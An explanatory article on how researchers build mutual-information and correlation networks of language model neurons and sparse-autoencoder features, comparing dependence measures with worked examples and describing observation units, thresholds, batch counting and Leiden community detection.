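# Mutual-information networks of language model features: how they are built and when they can be trusted

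## Neurons, features and why their joint activity is mapped

A mutual-information network of a language model is a graph of which internal parts of the model tend to be active together. Its nodes are units inside the model, either neurons or the "features" that a second, smaller network learns to extract from the model's activity. An edge joins two units if the statistical dependence between their activities, measured over a large body of text, exceeds a chosen threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Few published maps use it, and most instead use correlation or counts of how often two units fire together. Researchers build those maps in much the same way and use them for the same purpose, to find groups of units that belong together.

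### What a transformer does with a token

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers with two blocks each. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector before it, the attention output and the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model uses the final sum to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores are its prediction of the next token.

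Neurons sit inside the MLP block. The block multiplies its input vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the longer list, and its activation is that entry's value on a given token. A neuron "fires" when its activation is well away from zero. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

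In the gated MLPs of many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs produce each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each neuron as two units, one per sign. Anyone who builds a network with neurons as nodes has to make the same decision, because a single node for both signs would merge two different triggers.

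### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Many neurons in a language model fire on inputs that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to understand the model by interpreting its neurons one at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

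The best-known explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own combination of neurons rather than its own neuron. The combinations overlap, so every neuron takes part in many of them. This only works if most concepts are absent most of the time. Otherwise, interference between overlapping combinations cancels the benefit (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

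A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly in A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

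In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata gives a third account, in which most apparent polysemanticity is a kind of growth. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The three accounts differ on how arbitrary the mixture is, but the practical effect on a mutual-information network is similar, because a neuron that fires in several settings can acquire edges from all of them.

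### From neurons to features

In 2023 the field's answer was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let x be the vector of activations at some layer on one token. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number that sets how much of that direction is present. Each entry of the dictionary is a feature, and f is the feature's activation on that token. The SAE computes all the f values at once as f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

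The dictionary usually has more features than x has dimensions, so many different sums would reproduce x equally well. Training favours sparse sums, in which few features are active. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so most stay at zero on any given token.

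Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One of the 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely fired on DNA sequences, and no single neuron had the same function. A human rater who did not know which units were neurons and which were features gave the median neuron 0 for interpretability and the median slice of a feature's activity 12, where a score above about 8 meant "quite interpretable". Results like these made features the standard unit of analysis for the next few years.

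The dictionaries have since grown to cover whole models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. They have between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer, with 50 or 100 active on each token. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the total is more than two million features. In the smallest dictionaries, with 50 active, the average feature fires on roughly one token in 650.

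### Why a list of features is not enough

Nobody can read two million feature descriptions, and reading them one at a time would also miss how the features are related. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in their 512-feature dictionary, three in the 4,096-feature one and many more in the one with 16,384. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the last on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Someone who looked at only one of them would see only part of the concept. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

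A dictionary can also contain near-copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP block does to its input. In one large dictionary, most neurons with any matching feature had a few, usually one for each sign of the activation and occasionally a second copy.

Other units are distinct but work together on a task. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced which neurons contributed to the answer. Of the 257 with high scores, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer, so even a plausible group can have little effect. Arora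 and colleagues write that the field still needs a principled way to cluster neurons.

Safety is another reason to map joint activity. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that readings of single neurons can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects looks harmless but could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but it describes a combination that a list of single neurons would miss.

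Graphs of features date back to the first SAEs for language models. To show how features split, Bricken and colleagues drew a line between two features whenever the similarity of their activations (a form of cosine similarity, not mutual information) exceeded about 0.4. They chose this cut-off to give a graph small enough to look at but still rich in detail. That is a reasonable way to choose a threshold for an illustration, but it doesn't show which lines would have appeared by chance.

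### Independence, graphs and communities

Two yes/no events are statistically independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings and a certain bus is late on 10% of them. If the two are independent, they should coincide by chance on 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of mornings. If they instead coincide on 8%, the bus is late on 27% of wet mornings and 3% of dry ones, so the weather carries information about the bus. A late bus also carries information about the weather, raising the probability of rain from 30% to 80%, even though late buses do not cause rain. We also can't tell from these figures whether rain slows the bus directly or delays it by putting more cars on the road.

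The same arithmetic applies to features, with smaller numbers. Two features that each fire on one token in 650 should, if independent, fire together on about one token in 420,000. If they fire together on one in 5,000, that is about 85 times as often as chance predicts, even though each fires without the other 87% of the time. Features can also fire together less often than chance predicts. A base64 feature for letters and one for digits would tend not to fire on the same token but would tend to fire in the same documents, so the measured dependence changes with whether one observation is a token or a document.

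A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs. In a graph of who emails whom at a company, the nodes are people, and an edge joins two people who email each other regularly. A community is a group of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. In the email graph, the communities would probably resemble departments. Edges may have a weight, such as the number of emails, and a direction.

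A network of pairwise dependence has weighted edges without direction, because dependence is symmetric. It has one node per unit and pools each unit's activity over a whole body of text. A circuit, the kind of graph that Arora and colleagues draw, has arrows that represent causal influence. It counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and it explains behaviour on a particular task or input.

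Two features in such a graph may share an edge because the model uses them together, because one helps activate the other, because the same topics activate both, or because the SAE split one concept into two features. The edge can have the same score in all four cases. How much the graph shows about the model therefore depends on how well researchers can tell these cases apart.

### Neurons or features as nodes

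Until recently most researchers would have said that the nodes should be features. Work from 2026 has reopened the matter.

Arora and colleagues measured how few units can produce a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B beginnings of sentences such as "The parents", kept a small set of units running, fixed the others at their average activation, and checked whether the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, which is similar to the size of circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block instead of the neurons inside it, and that choice alone made circuits about a hundred times larger. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow test, but the result removes one of the main reasons for ruling neurons out.

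Several groups then re-examined what individual neurons mean. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have one dominant role, while some are polysemantic. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for another Qwen model is that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (one sign of one neuron) have one main job, though he acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda objected to this looseness and did not think the work changed the overall picture.

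*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, the same neuron can contribute to unrelated subjects on different occasions. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron adds the name John both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is clear each time, but a dependence network pools the occasions. The network could well link this neuron to units for hacking and to units for scripture, connecting two subjects that have only a name in common.

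Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the two kinds of node, neurons and transcoder features, most directly. Neurons were about as interpretable as features at their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable over the full range. Features also captured more specific concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did.

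But many features closely matched a single neuron. In late layers, these features made up over half of all feature activations, so a feature network and a neuron network of the same layer will partly overlap. They were also much more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 8,100 matched a neuron, and about 94% of those reappeared, compared with about 9% of the rest. If SAEs behave similarly, many edges between features would be hard to look for in a second dictionary, because the features they connect would be missing.

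Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model and stay the same whoever studies it. But their activations are rarely exactly zero, so researchers must define "active" before they can count co-activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep roughly the 50 strongest activations in a layer on each token and treat the rest as off. The evidence on weak activations favours some rule of this kind, because a score computed over a neuron's whole range would draw heavily on activations that are the hardest to interpret and that, in the tests by Tigges and colleagues, the model could mostly do without.

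## Mutual information as the weight of an edge

Once researchers have settled when a unit counts as active, each unit becomes an on/off variable. A score for a pair of units is then computed from four numbers: how often both are active, how often only the first is, how often only the second is, and how often neither is. Mutual information (MI) combines these into one number, as do several simpler measures, and the choice of measure can determine which edges a network contains.

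### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an on/off feature measures how uncertain we are about whether it will fire. For a feature with firing rate p, it is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A feature that fires on half of all tokens has the highest possible entropy, ln 2 or 0.693 nats. One that fires on 0.1% of tokens has an entropy of only 0.0079 nats, because a guess of "off" is almost always right.

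MI, the average drop in this uncertainty once we know whether the other feature fired, is

MI(X, Y) = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where a and b each run over "on" and "off", so the sum has four terms. Here p(a, b) is the share of observations with that combination, and p(a) p(b) is the share that independence predicts. If every combination occurs exactly as often as independence predicts, all four logarithms are zero and so is MI. Otherwise the total is positive, although single terms can be negative. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply this formula to SAE features, treating each feature as on or off for each sample of text.

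The formula also works with more than two states. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) sorts neuron activations into bins, instead of splitting them into active and inactive at a single threshold, and then computes the MI between every pair of neurons in a network.

### A rare pair and a common pair

Two invented pairs of features show how MI behaves. In the rare pair, each feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, close to the average of one in 650 in the smallest *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, and half of each feature's firings coincide with the other's. In the common pair, each feature fires on 30% of observations, and both fire on 12%. A 30% rate would be very high for single tokens but not for longer observations, since a feature that fires at random on one token in 650 appears in about a third of 256-token passages.

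| Per million observations | Rare pair | Expected by chance | Common pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 500 | 1 | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Only the first fires | 500 | 999 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| Only the second fires | 500 | 999 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| Neither fires | 998,500 | 998,001 | 520,000 | 490,000 |

For the rare pair, the terms of the formula come to

0.0005 × ln 500 + 2 × 0.0005 × ln 0.5005 + 0.9985 × ln 1.0005 ≈ 0.0029 nats

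and for the common pair to

0.12 × ln 1.333 + 2 × 0.18 × ln 0.857 + 0.52 × ln 1.061 ≈ 0.0099 nats.

By this measure the common pair is more than three times as strong. Yet the rare features coincide 500 times as often as chance predicts, and the common ones only a third more often. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation of two on/off variables, gives the opposite order. If p and q are the two firing rates and c is the share of observations in which both features fire, then

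φ = (c − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

which is about 0.50 for the rare pair and 0.14 for the common one.

Raw MI favours common features because it can never exceed the entropy of either feature, and a feature that is almost always off has little entropy. Even if the two rare features were exact copies of each other, their MI would be 0.0079 nats, still below that of the loosely related common pair. A network that kept only the highest raw scores would fill up with edges between frequently active features and could leave out perfect duplicates among the rare ones. Raw MI correctly measures how much one feature reduces uncertainty about another, but it is the wrong scale for finding groups of features that belong together.

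### Dividing by entropy

The usual remedy is to divide MI by some function of the two entropies. Bhalla and colleagues use the geometric mean, √(H(X) H(Y)). In both example pairs the two features have equal entropy, so the result is the fraction of one feature's uncertainty that the other removes. This fraction is 0.0029 / 0.0079 ≈ 0.37 for the rare pair and 0.0099 / 0.611 ≈ 0.016 for the common pair. The rare pair, which had the lower MI, now scores more than twenty times as high as the common pair.

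The geometric mean has a precedent in work on comparing clusterings. Strehl and Ghosh (2002), in *Cluster Ensembles*, preferred it because the MI of a variable with itself is its entropy, so dividing by the square root of the product of the two entropies mirrors cosine similarity, which divides the inner product of two vectors by their lengths. This is an argument from analogy, and dividing by any upper bound on MI would also give a score between 0 and 1. *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms* (2011) lists five such bounds, which in increasing order are the smaller entropy, the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean, the larger entropy, and the joint entropy (the uncertainty about both variables together).

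The first four are identical when two features fire equally often, but can differ widely when they don't. Suppose a feature for one programming keyword fires on 0.1% of tokens, always within the 10% on which a general code feature fires. Their MI is 0.0023 nats. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives 0.29, by the geometric mean 0.046, by the arithmetic mean 0.014, and by either of the other two 0.007. This is a reason to divide by the smaller entropy when looking for edges between specific features and the general ones that contain them, and by the larger when looking for near-duplicates.

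*Structure and inference in annotated networks* (2015) favours dividing by the smaller entropy for a different reason. When one set of labels perfectly predicts another, this gives 1, while dividing by the mean or the larger entropy can give less. This difference matters for labels with many values but not for on/off features, because one on/off feature can fully determine another only by always matching it or always being its opposite. In both cases the entropies are equal, and all five versions give 1.

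Normalised MI still depends on firing rate. Two features that each fire on 10% of tokens, with half of those firings coinciding, get a normalised MI of 0.19, compared with 0.37 for the rare pair, which has the same proportion of coincidences. Phi changes less, from 0.50 for the rare pair to 0.44. Normalised MI is also guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for discrete states, such as on/off. *Accurate estimation of the normalized mutual information of multidimensional data* (2024) points out that these bounds can fail for continuous quantities, which include activation strengths.

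### When MI is half of phi squared

For weakly dependent features, phi nearly determines MI. Let d = c − pq be the amount by which joint firing exceeds chance. With the firing rates fixed, d determines all four cells of the table. The "both" and "neither" cells exceed their expected shares by d, and the two cells in which only one feature fires fall short of theirs by d.

Take a cell with expected share e and deviation d. Its term in the MI formula is (e + d) ln(1 + d/e). If d is small compared with e, the logarithm is about d/e − d²/2e², and the whole term is about d + d²/2e. The deviations themselves cancel when the four cells are added up, two being positive and two negative. What remains is

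MI ≈ (d²/2) × [ 1/(pq) + 1/(p(1 − q)) + 1/((1 − p)q) + 1/((1 − p)(1 − q)) ]

The bracket simplifies to 1 / (p(1 − p) q(1 − q)), which makes the right-hand side exactly φ²/2.

For the common pair, φ²/2 gives 0.0102 nats, close to the true 0.0099. For the rare pair it gives 0.125, more than 40 times the true value. The approximation is accurate only when every cell is near its expected share, and the rare pair's "both" cell is at 500 times its share. The approximation can fail even when φ is small. If two features each fire on 0.1% of tokens, a φ of 0.01 means that they fire together 11 times as often as expected by chance, and φ²/2 overstates their MI about threefold.

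When units fire often and depend on each other weakly, a network weighted by raw MI is nearly the same as one weighted by squared correlation. For rare features, the two measures can rank pairs very differently, so it matters a good deal which one a study used.

### Mutual information has no sign

Squaring phi removes its sign, and MI has no sign either. Suppose the features in the common pair fired together on 6% of observations instead of 12%, where chance predicts 9%. Phi would be −0.14, and MI would be 0.0107 nats, slightly higher than before. In an MI network, the edge between these features would thus be heavier than when they fired together more often than chance predicts, and a community could contain features that are seldom active at the same time.

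Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, dealt with this in a related setting. They trained one encoder for each of five text-embedding models to describe each news article with 16 on/off bits, then used normalised MI to match the bits of different encoders. Of the 160 matches, 109 were positive and 51 were negative, meaning that one bit tended to be on when its partner was off. Iacus and Qi used the sign of phi to tell them apart and looked for communities among the positive matches only. None of the negative matches fell inside a community, so including them would have linked groups that the positive matches keep apart.

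Correlation avoids the problem. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) joins two neurons if their correlation over 1,000 contexts is above 0.1 or below −0.1, and gives the edge the sign of the correlation.

Mutual exclusion between rare features adds very little to MI. If features with firing rates p and q never fire together, the "both" term of MI is zero. The two terms for one feature firing alone contribute about pq each, and the "neither" term contributes about −pq, for a total of about pq. At 0.1% each, that is a millionth of a nat, roughly 2,900 times less than the rare pair's score. Phi is also close to zero, since at these rates it can't go below about −0.001. The base64 features for letters and for digits could therefore look independent token by token even if they never shared a token. At these rates, independent features would fire together on only about one token in a million, so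 never seeing them together is little evidence that they exclude each other.

The lack of a sign therefore matters most when units are often active. The bits in Iacus and Qi's main example are each on for 34% to 40% of articles, and features counted over long passages can reach similar rates. It matters less in token-level networks of sparse features. Two features that each fire on 1% of tokens and never fire together have a normalised MI of 0.0018, so any substantial score between features that rare must come from co-activation.

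### Simpler measures of co-occurrence

Many maps use scores that need no logarithms:

- The Jaccard similarity is the number of observations in which both features fire, divided by the number in which at least one does.
- The Dice score is twice the joint count, divided by the sum of the two features' own counts.
- The overlap coefficient is the joint count divided by the count of the rarer feature.
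- The simple matching coefficient is the share of observations in which both features are in the same state, on or off.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) uses only one logarithm, ln(c/pq), which comes from the "both" term of the MI formula. PMI measures how many times more often two features coincide than chance predicts.

| Measure | Rare pair | Common pair | Two independent features, each on 60% of the time |
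|---|---|---|---|
| MI (nats) | 0.0029 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Normalised MI | 0.37 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| PMI (nats) | 6.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Simple matching | 0.999 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

All eight measures rank feature pairs in the same order if the pairs have the same two firing rates and the features in each pair fire together more often than chance predicts. The rankings differ only in how they order pairs when firing rates vary from one pair to another.

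Jaccard, Dice and overlap don't correct for chance overlap. In the table, two unrelated features score higher than both related pairs because they are on most of the time. This hardly matters for token-level features that fire once in a thousand tokens, because their chance overlap is close to zero, but it matters a lot for long passages. Simple matching counts tokens where neither feature fires as agreement, so two unrelated features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens match on 99.8% of them.

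PMI corrects for chance and distinguishes positive from negative association, but it can give very high scores to rare features. If two features each fire only once in a million tokens, and on the same token, their PMI is 13.8 nats, more than twice that of the rare pair that fires together 500 times. Phi, Jaccard and normalised MI all give this pair their maximum score of 1, while its raw MI is only 0.000015 nats. Researchers using any of these measures except raw MI need to require a minimum number of firings before they trust a score.

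### Testing the measures against feature geometry

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these measures on a real model to find out whether features that fire together also have similar directions in the SAE's dictionary.

Li and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded the activity of about 16,000 SAE features at layer 12. They counted a feature as firing if its activation was above 1. They took at most four blocks of 256 tokens from each document, and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. They scored every pair of features with Jaccard, Dice, overlap, simple matching and phi in turn, then applied spectral clustering, which divides the features into a chosen number of groups with high scores inside each group.

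Li and colleagues called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. When they used phi as the measure and divided the features into two groups, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for long scientific papers. To label the lobes, they ran another 10,000 documents and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block of text. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures they used.

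They then checked each set of lobes against the features' directions in two ways. In one test they clustered the features by direction alone and measured how well the result agreed with the lobes. In the other they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Phi did best on both. (The agreement score in the first test is itself a form of MI, but between two sets of cluster labels. Neither MI nor PMI was among the measures of co-occurrence they tried.)

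For the phi lobes, the two results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from what shuffled labels and random directions produced, which rules out chance. But with 16,000 features, even modest agreement would be many standard deviations from zero, so these figures don't measure how closely the lobes follow the geometry.

Phi probably did best because it is the only one of the five measures that corrects for chance overlap, which is common in 256-token blocks. About 41 features are active on an average token, so the average feature fires on one token in 400. If those firings were scattered at random, the feature would appear in almost half of all blocks. At such rates MI is often close to φ²/2, so it would probably rank positively associated pairs much as phi does. But code features and prose features tend to appear in different blocks, and because MI is unsigned, it could link them as strongly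 as it links two code features. Anyone repeating the experiment with MI would have to restore the sign of each association before clustering.

The lobes are the middle of three scales in the paper, and the findings at the other two don't depend on which features fire together. On the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms of directions, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, the parallelograms became much clearer after they removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as one for word length. On the largest scale, they found that the cloud of feature directions is far from round. Its spread falls off from one axis to the next roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers.

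Geometry may also not be the right standard for a measure of co-activation. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that direction and co-activation can vary independently. Even an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly can contain two features that share a direction but never fire together, or two features at right angles that always fire together. Features that share a direction but never fire together can arise when an SAE splits one concept by context, because both halves keep the original direction but fire in different contexts. A measure that gave these halves a low score would describe their firing correctly, but a test like that of Li and colleagues would count the score as an error. Li and colleagues' result is a good reason to use phi to find broad groups of features with similar directions, at least in the layer they tested,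 but it does not settle whether phi or normalised MI is the better measure of dependence.

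## Building the network step by step

Geneticists worked out the basic procedure in the 1990s, with genes in place of features. *Reverse Engineering Cellular Networks with Information Theoretic Methods* (Villaverde, Ross and Banga, 2013) traces it to a 1998 conference, where one group treated each gene as either on or off and another divided the MI of two genes by the larger of their entropies. In 2000 Atul Butte and Isaac Kohane proposed the relevance network, which links two genes if their MI exceeds a threshold. Butte, Tamayo and colleagues applied the idea to 7,245 genes in 60 cancer cell lines, looking for genes that affect how cancers respond to drugs (*Discovering functional relationships between RNA expression and chemotherapeutic susceptibility using relevance networks*, 2000).

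Mutual-information networks were originally used to cluster genes. Some later researchers used the edges to infer which genes regulate which. For example, *Large-Scale Mapping and Validation of Escherichia coli Transcriptional Regulation* kept only the edges between a gene and a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off. Maps of language model features are mostly used for clustering too. They are built from far more observations than gene networks, because text is easier to get than cell samples, but they also have far more pairs to score.

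### Layer, dictionary and text

A dictionary of N features has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A commonly used SAE for the small GPT-2 model has 24,576 features, which makes about 302 million pairs. A dictionary of 65,536 features has 2.1 billion pairs, and the two million features that *Qwen-Scope* provides for one model would make about two trillion. The number of pairs is one reason most networks cover a single layer.

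Features at different layers are often copies of each other. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes graphs that link similar features across layers. The simpler communities in these graphs were often long chains with one feature per layer, all responding to much the same tokens. In one of the more informative communities, an early feature detected "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a later one responded only to evidence in court.

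Researchers can also reduce the number of nodes before they score any pairs. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, wanted a map of the concepts in a biology textbook, but many of the most active features tracked punctuation, formatting or general prose. They ranked features by how much more each one fired in that book than in textbooks on history and geology, and by how concentrated it was in particular parts of the biology book. They kept the top 30,000 and used an automated review to remove those with no visible link to biology.

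The choice of text limits what the network can contain. A feature for Python code will have few or no edges in a network built from a biology textbook, even if the model closely connects it with other code features.

### What counts as one observation

An observation can be a token, a sentence, a fixed window of tokens or a whole document. Suppose a million tokens of text consist of 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens each, and 1,000 of these sentences contain one pair of brackets each. One feature fires on opening brackets and another on closing brackets. The two features look unrelated when the observations are tokens, with a phi of −0.001, because they never fire on the same token, but when the observations are sentences, phi and normalised MI are both 1 because the features always fire together. If the text is instead divided into 200 chapters with five pairs of brackets in each, both features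 are on in every chapter, so their entropy is zero and neither score can be computed.

Winnicki and colleagues tried sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters as units on the same book. They recorded which features were present in each sentence, and counted a feature as present in a larger unit if any of its sentences contained it. They scored pairs of features by Jaccard similarity instead of MI, and linked each feature to the features most similar to it. To see whether the graphs reflected the book's organisation, they labelled each feature with the chapter and subchapter in which it was most prominent.

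| One observation | Match with chapters | Match with subchapters | Edge weight within one chapter | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.01 | 0.85 | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 2.19 | 0.84 | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 1.11 | 0.23 | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.98 |

The two "match" columns give a scaled MI between groups in the graph and the book's own divisions. The scale is not capped at 1, so the numbers are only useful for comparing rows. The distance ratio is the average distance in the graph between features from the same chapter, divided by the average for features from different chapters.

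When each observation is a sentence, 87% of the edge weight joins features from the same chapter. This falls to 23% when each observation is a chapter, and features from the same chapter are then hardly any closer together than others. A chapter is a very coarse unit, so two features count as co-active even if each fires only once, thirty pages apart, and a book with 20 chapters gives only 20 observations. Broad features also appear in nearly every chapter, and Jaccard doesn't correct for the resulting chance overlap. A network weighted by phi or MI might deteriorate less.

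The filter favoured features that were concentrated in parts of the book, which probably raises all the scores. The comparison between rows is more reliable, because the four graphs use the same features. Short units do better in that comparison, but there is no clear winner between sentences and paragraphs, since each does better on two of the four measures.

### When a feature counts as active

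The simplest rule is to count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) do in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* This rule can still exclude weak activations, because many SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations and set the rest to zero.

A fixed cut-off above zero, such as the value of 1 that Li and colleagues used, removes more weak activations but affects features unequally. If one feature typically reaches 40 when its concept is present and another reaches only 2, the same cut-off will remove much more of the second feature's activity. Winnicki and colleagues therefore gave each feature its own cut-off. They took the feature's strongest activation in each sentence and set the cut-off from the distribution of those values over the book, with safeguards for rare features.

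Researchers have to choose the activity rule and the unit of observation together. If a feature counts as "on" for a whole document after firing once, many features will be on in long documents that have little to do with the documents' subject. A researcher who wants long observations can instead require a feature to fire on some minimum share of the tokens.

### Counting pairs in batches

The computer doesn't need to go through the text once for each of the 302 million pairs. It processes the text in batches and writes each batch as a table X, with one row per observation, one column per feature, and a 1 wherever a feature is active. The matrix product

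C = XᵀX

then gives all the joint counts for the batch at once. The entry in row i and column j is the number of observations in which features i and j were both active. The diagonal entry for feature i is the number in which it was active at all. Adding up the C tables from all batches gives the totals for the whole corpus, and the activations themselves can be thrown away.

These totals and the number of observations, T, are enough to compute any of the scores in the previous section. The number of observations in which only the first feature fires is that feature's own count minus the joint count, and likewise for the second. The number in which neither fires is T minus both features' own counts, plus the joint count. For the rare pair in the previous section, this is 1,000,000 − 2,000 + 500 = 998,500.

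For 24,576 features, C has 604 million entries and takes up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. For 65,536 features, it takes up 17 gigabytes. The size doesn't depend on the amount of text, so adding observations takes more time but no more memory. Storing the counts in bfloat16, a 16-bit format used for much of the arithmetic in language models, can make them wrong, because a running count that goes up by one at a time gets stuck at 256.

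### Cutting the graph

Almost every pair of features has a nonzero score, so the next step is to decide which pairs become edges. One can keep all pairs above a fixed score, keep the top few percent, or keep a set number of neighbours for each feature. None of these rules alone establishes that an edge is stronger than chance would produce.

A single cut-off for the whole graph tends to concentrate the edges in one part of it. *Estimating genomic coexpression networks using first-order conditional independence* gives an example with 5,007 genes and a cut-off of 0.5. Of the 13,049 edges, 12,907 fell within one connected group of 1,543 genes. Most of the other genes had no edges or just one. Keeping a set number of neighbours per node avoids this, but it gives edges to features that aren't closely related to anything.

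### How the Leiden algorithm finds communities

Traag and colleagues published the Leiden algorithm in 2019. Researchers usually have it look for the division of a graph with the highest modularity, which compares the edge weight inside communities with what one would expect if the edges were rewired at random. It is

Q = Σ [ w/W − γ (k/2W)² ]

where the sum runs over communities, W is the total edge weight in the graph, w is the weight inside the community, and k is the sum of its nodes' edge weights, so that inside edges count twice. The resolution γ is usually 1. Higher values give more and smaller communities.

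In a simple example, six features form two triangles joined by one edge, and all seven edges have weight 1. If each triangle is a community, w is 3 and k is 7 for both, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. This division has a higher Q than putting all six features in one community, which gives 0, or moving one of the two features on the connecting edge to the other triangle's community, which gives about 0.12.

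A large graph has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm improves one step by step:

1. Each feature starts as its own community. The algorithm visits the features in random order and moves each one to the neighbouring community that raises Q the most, until no single move helps.
2. It then looks inside each community, starts again from single features, and merges only those that are well connected to the rest of the community. A loosely connected community may break into several pieces here.
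3. It treats each piece as a single node, adds up the edge weights between pieces, and repeats the process on this smaller graph until nothing changes.

Because of its second step, Leiden guarantees that every community is connected, which the older Louvain algorithm does not. Louvain can move the only feature linking two parts of a community into a different community. The two parts then have no edge between them but are still labelled as one community.

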